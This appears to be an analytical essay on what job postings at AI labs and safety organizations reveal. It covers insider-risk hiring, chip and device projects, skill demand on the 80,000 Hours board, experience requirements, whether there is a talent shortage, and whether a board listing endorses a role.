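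The wording of postings gives details that counts leave out. According to Huxiu, OpenAI sought an insider-risk investigator in early 2024 with three years' experience, for $140,000 to $275,000. By late 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, for $230,400 to $500,000. Anthropic had one opening for an engineer to track state-backed hackers and another for an insider-risk investigator whose duties included sensitive interviews with staff. It is reasonable to infer that both labs had come to see countering espionage as a job for professionals.

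Other evidence backs this up. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. The arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a conference room made the subject famous, but it happened in October 2026, too late to explain most of that year's recruiting.

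Postings would not show cuts to the same teams. The Information's *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses* reports in its headline that OpenAI laid off some "insider risk" employees.

It is hard to say whether these jobs count as safety roles. Keeping a dangerous model out of a hostile government's hands is clearly a safety measure, but insider-risk teams also pursue leaks, and some leaks concern safety. Huxiu reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October after a leak investigation. The three deny leaking, and OpenAI says it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. A count of safety jobs that includes security roles also includes the work of pursuing leaks.

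### Policy jobs

The word "policy" in a job title is easy to misread as lobbying. In two Anthropic titles, it means the company's rules for using its own products. The policy manager for chemical weapons needed a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a similar field. The policy lead for cyber harms, though based in the Washington office, controls access to the company's models.

Searching by location or by the word "government" creates a different problem, because it picks up sales jobs. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found ten government sales roles at OpenAI and ten at Anthropic, covering civilian agencies, defense, and state and local government. Only one of OpenAI's and two of Anthropic's were specifically for national security. xAI had three government sales roles, one aimed at the US government and two at governments abroad.

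Public records are a better source on lobbying than job postings. US law requires companies that lobby the federal government above a small threshold to file quarterly reports listing their spending, the issues they lobbied on and their lobbyists' names. An observer who suspects that a new "policy" hire is a lobbyist can look for the name there. A posting may give earlier notice, but only if the duties it lists include trying to influence legislation or officials.

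### Inferences checked against events

The postings in the Chinese study are easy to check against revenue for two of the companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, because both publish their figures. Most of Z.ai's go-to-market postings were for selling to other businesses, while most of MiniMax's were for marketing. In 2025 Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue by running models on customers' own infrastructure, and MiniMax earned about 70% from consumer products such as Talkie, a companion app. Hiring locations also matched revenue. MiniMax was recruiting in San Francisco and at least ten other places outside mainland China, and 73% of its revenue came from international markets, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai.

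The postings therefore reflected the businesses well. But they date from June 2026 and the revenue figures are from earlier years, so Wu and colleagues did not predict anything. They read Moonshot's postings the same way as MiniMax's, but had no revenue figures for Moonshot to check that reading against. A better test would be Z.ai's opening for someone to win large corporate customers in the United States. If that effort succeeds, Z.ai's international share should rise well above 9.8%.

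Denain and Hutcheson made something close to a forecast about OpenAI. From 15 open roles in March 2026, they inferred that the company was working on a portable consumer device with a camera and its own AI chip, able to run AI models without a data center. One posting mentioned imaging systems for a battery-powered product, and two jobs in Singapore suggested a move toward manufacturing. The hardware project was already public, since OpenAI had announced in 2025 that it was buying a hardware start-up co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. The postings added details specific enough to test, since a device without a camera would count against the inference.

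Their comparison of chip programs soon became outdated. In March OpenAI had 21 open roles connected with designing its own chips and Anthropic had none, consistent with their statement that Anthropic had no such program. The first report that Anthropic was planning one came in April (Wang, 2026, *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team*). On August 5 Anthropic confirmed that it was building a team and hiring engineers for it (Milwaukee Sun, *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*). Later that month a chip veteran from Google joined its computing team (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware*).

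Denain and Hutcheson may still have been right about March, since Anthropic could have made its decision afterward. But anyone who took the empty category as a sign of Anthropic's longer-term strategy would have been wrong within months. A missing posting is much weaker evidence than an actual posting, especially for a new project, which a few senior people can start before anyone writes an advertisement. Even in November, Anthropic's chip team had only 15 people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026), fewer than the number of chip jobs OpenAI was advertising in March.

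Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which may show whether the careers page gave any warning. If the archive reaches back far enough, it should contain the date of Anthropic's first chip-design posting. If that date falls between the March count and the first press report in April, someone checking the page every day could have noticed Anthropic's interest in chip design before the press reported it, but if it falls after August 5, the postings only followed the announcement.

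## How job seekers use postings to choose skills

Job seekers read the same postings to decide what to learn, usually assuming that employers have trouble finding the skills they keep asking for and that learning those skills should therefore pay. But postings don't show how many people apply, so they can't establish that a skill is scarce. Suppose employers advertise 100 research jobs and 20 security jobs a year, and 5,000 qualified people want the research jobs while 200 want the security jobs. Research has five times as many postings, but there are 50 qualified people for each research job and only 10 for each security job.

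### Skills on the 80,000 Hours job board

The most detailed count of skills uses the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and lists jobs it thinks could help with problems such as catastrophic risks from AI. One analyst obtained the board's data on 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, from March 13, 2023 to March 9, 2026, and counted their skill tags. The board gave each posting one or more tags. In the table, "AI labs" means Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Leadership roles are jobs at any employer whose titles include a word like "director", "head" or "chief".

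| Skill tag | All 3,654 postings | 645 at AI labs | 349 leadership roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 7% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | not given | 52% |

(The operations figures are somewhat too high, because until mid-2024 that tag also covered strategy.)

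The most common pairs of tags were research with policy (11.3% of all postings), research with software engineering (9.9%) and software engineering with information security (6.3%). Almost half the postings with a policy or software engineering tag also had a research tag. The analyst advised people in those fields to learn research. The analyst also recommended information security, operations and outreach as skills that AI safety training programs tend to neglect. For leadership, the analyst recommended combining management with operations, strategy or policy, and thought turning researchers into leaders was probably the wrong approach.

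The leadership advice is poorly supported because the tags cover only a job's main skills. Almost half of these chiefs, directors and heads have no management tag, though most of them surely manage people, so the tags could easily omit a research background too. The analyst also warned against reading much into the low research figure.

The information security finding looks stronger, but the board's editors produced part of the gap. The tag appears on 49% of lab postings and, by subtraction, on 12% of the rest. However, 80,000 Hours lists only safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November 2026 it had 28 for OpenAI, which had 749 open roles on its own careers page in August. The 49% is therefore a share of the few jobs left after the editors have dropped sales, product and most engineering jobs. The figure is useful to someone who would only consider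 the kinds of jobs the board lists, but it is a poor guide to what labs need in general.

Editors' choices about which jobs to list can also look like trends in hiring. 80,000 Hours' March 2025 *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Research was the most requested skill and outreach trailed. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023, when 80,000 Hours also moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Staff who had just decided policy was the best path may well have looked harder for policy jobs.

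If the newer dataset covers the same kinds of jobs, its total implies roughly 125 postings a month from January 2025 to March 2026, so the growth continued. Some of that growth may come from the board's staff getting better at finding jobs, as they acknowledged in 2025.

### Years of experience

Applicants also want to know how much experience they need. Wu and colleagues compared the minimum experience in postings for technical staff on June 23, 2026, and found an average of 5.5 years at US labs and 1.6 years at Chinese labs. Part of that difference depends on how they counted postings that list no minimum. In one note, they count these postings as zero years. In another, they leave them out, except for campus recruitment postings, which they count as zero.

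How we count postings that don't specify years of experience can change the average a lot. If two of a lab's postings require four years and two give no number, the average is four years if we exclude the last two and two years if we count them as zero. When Wu and colleagues used only explicit figures, the US average stayed at 5.5 years and the Chinese average rose to 3.4, which narrowed the gap from 3.9 years to 2.1.

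If these are simple averages across postings, slightly more than half of the Chinese postings behind the 1.6 figure were counted as requiring no experience. That is correct for any campus postings, and leaving them out makes Chinese labs look less open to new graduates than they are. But if the employer just didn't mention experience, the zero is a guess, and an applicant would be unwise to rely on it.

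Many postings at safety organizations also give no minimum years of experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 open roles at eight of these organizations, taken directly from their hiring systems on June 17. Only 11 roles gave a minimum, with a median of four years. Of the 69 roles, 46% had explicitly senior titles, and only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers.

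The 80,000 Hours report from 2025 is more encouraging, since most of its listings were for people with one to nine years of experience. Much of the disagreement could come from different definitions. A job that requires three years of experience is junior by the board's standard, but the snapshot counts a job as early-career only if it has an entry-level title or a minimum of two years or less. Both sources warn that employers often fill senior jobs without advertising them.

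### Whether there is a shortage

Job postings rarely include applicant numbers, but MATS, a large fellowship that pairs about 120 people per round with AI safety researchers as mentors, publishes its own. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) got offers. The empirical research track had the most applicants, 1,683, and 6.4% of them got offers. The compute infrastructure track had the fewest, 277, and 2.2% of them got offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the figures overlap, but they suggest that a less crowded specialty isn't necessarily easier to get into.

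Applicants report similar crowding for jobs as for fellowships. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked how the field could be short of people when every new role on the job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, answered that many impressive applicants lack the particular skills and knowledge of the field that a role requires, and that organizations can't manage many more people even if they want them. Nick replied that any employer with 300 good applicants can be picky, and that employers who are truly short of workers hire people who need some training, as technology companies did during the pandemic.

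Both accounts are plausible, and 23 interviews that MATS held with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 help to reconcile them. The main constraint was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. An organization without a spare supervisor will turn down a capable beginner and keep advertising for a researcher who needs no help, even though the scarce skill is supervision.

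Even experienced professionals can find it hard to move into AI safety. In *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in other fields described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

Some people see long-unfilled jobs as proof of a shortage. Kaufman (2019), in *Simultaneous Shortage and Oversupply*, was puzzled that programming jobs at organizations such as OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to stay unfilled even though many programmers wanted such work. In Kaufman's small survey of 40 people, mostly engineers, 30% were interested in moving to more valuable work and another 40% were potentially interested. Kaufman suggested that the jobs might be in the wrong cities, pay too little or require exceptional ability, and that good candidates might wrongly rule themselves out.

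One commenter objected that some of the openings Kaufman linked to were not necessarily safety jobs. A list of current openings also doesn't show how long each has been open, and even an old one may be an evergreen posting that regularly leads to hires. If the obstacle to filling a job is its location or pay, learning another programming language won't help.

### What gets people hired

The requirements in a posting may not decide who gets the job. In the MATS interviews, the strongest evidence in a candidate's favor was having worked with them directly, or a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had, which counted for more than credentials, job interviews or even publications. Labs also tended to choose their own engineers for jobs that turn safety research into working products.

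Many successful applicants don't come through the job board. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports that the board supplied about 21% of top candidates, based on usable answers from 45 employers surveyed about its value.

Listing more kinds of AI safety programs seems to help applicants very little. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested whether applicants who listed more kinds were more likely to end up on a mentor's ranked list, and found an AUC of 0.525. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one would have listed more kinds about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. MATS suggested instead asking applicants what they had built, published or contributed.

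A skill can also lose value while the applicant is learning it. The organizations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years, as AI agents take over more of the coding. They expected research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, to become more important. The midpoint of the 3,654-posting dataset is September 2024, so someone who uses it to choose a two-year degree starting in early 2027 will be looking for work more than four years after that midpoint.

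### The claim about evaluation jobs

A newer claim is that safety hiring has shifted toward testing models. In 2026 the operator of AI Safety Careers, a curated job board, wrote that three kinds of work were growing explosively at labs and government institutes: evaluating what models can do, red teaming (trying to make them misbehave) and preparing for severe risks. The operator also claimed that anyone who searched only for "AI Safety Engineer" would miss 90% of the market.

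The operator's months of reading careers pages give the claims some weight, but the operator gave no counts for either one and no visible basis for the 90% figure. Someone who runs a job tracker also has an interest in describing jobs as hard to find. The bigger problem is classification, which the operator called the hardest part of running the tracker. Infrastructure for evaluations was one of the borderline cases, and it is also among the jobs that are supposed to be booming. OpenAI's misalignment job, which includes building tests, could count as alignment research or as evaluation. Searching for more titles is still good advice, since labs use so many different ones for safety roles.

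### Whether a listing endorses the job

Applicants who rely on a curated board are also relying on its editors to know what a job involves. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, argued that 80,000 Hours should stop sending people to OpenAI, partly because the company had broken its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team. Barnes replied that the board doesn't endorse organizations. A person who keeps OpenAI's models from leaking does useful work even if the company is reckless. Barnes added that since the previous month the board had posted only information security and direct safety roles at OpenAI. (The 2025 trend report mentions fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the preceding year. This stricter rule may account for some of the drop.)

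Raemon then questioned a posting for a researcher in Alignment Science. The duties included writing code to train models and running experiments, and Raemon thought it 60% likely that the job was really about making models more capable, with token mentions of alignment. Raemon asked how the board would know if OpenAI were calling jobs "alignment" when they didn't help.

Barnes was relying mainly on OpenAI's description of the team and didn't expect it to be a straightforward lie. Publishing no relevant safety research within about a year, or stating a new goal with less focus on safety, would count against listing a team's roles. Raemon answered that the broken promise had already shown how little OpenAI's written statements could be trusted, and that the company wouldn't need to lie because "alignment" is loose enough to cover a lot of ordinary product work.

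Raemon seems right on this narrower point. A job board can endorse a role without endorsing the company, but it is still trusting the company if it relies on the company's description of the role. Barnes's publication test is a good independent check, although it takes a year and doesn't suit security teams, which have good reasons not to publish.

80,000 Hours still says that a listing endorses the role, not the organization, and encourages applicants to research employers themselves. *OpenAI*, its job board page on the company, says that 80,000 Hours does "not recommend almost any roles" there and is confident only about those in safety and security. Its review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* warns that some roles at such companies may be extremely harmful and that people who take one should be willing to leave.

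### Checking a skill before learning it

An applicant can check most of this before spending a year on a skill:

1. Compare dated postings for the same kind of job from several employers, going back at least a year. Saved copies are best because labs rewrite their postings. A skill that keeps appearing in the duties is a safer choice than one that appears once under preferred qualifications.
2. Ask people who do the job now what they worked on last week, and what the last few people hired could already do when they arrived.
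3. Look up what the team has released in the past year, such as papers, tools or test results. For a security team there may be nothing to find, so the conversations with staff have to carry more weight.
4. Ask the recruiter how many people applied last time and how many were good enough to interview. If 300 applicants for one job already had the skill, learning it would only make the applicant number 301. If the employer struggled to find three, the skill may really be scarce.
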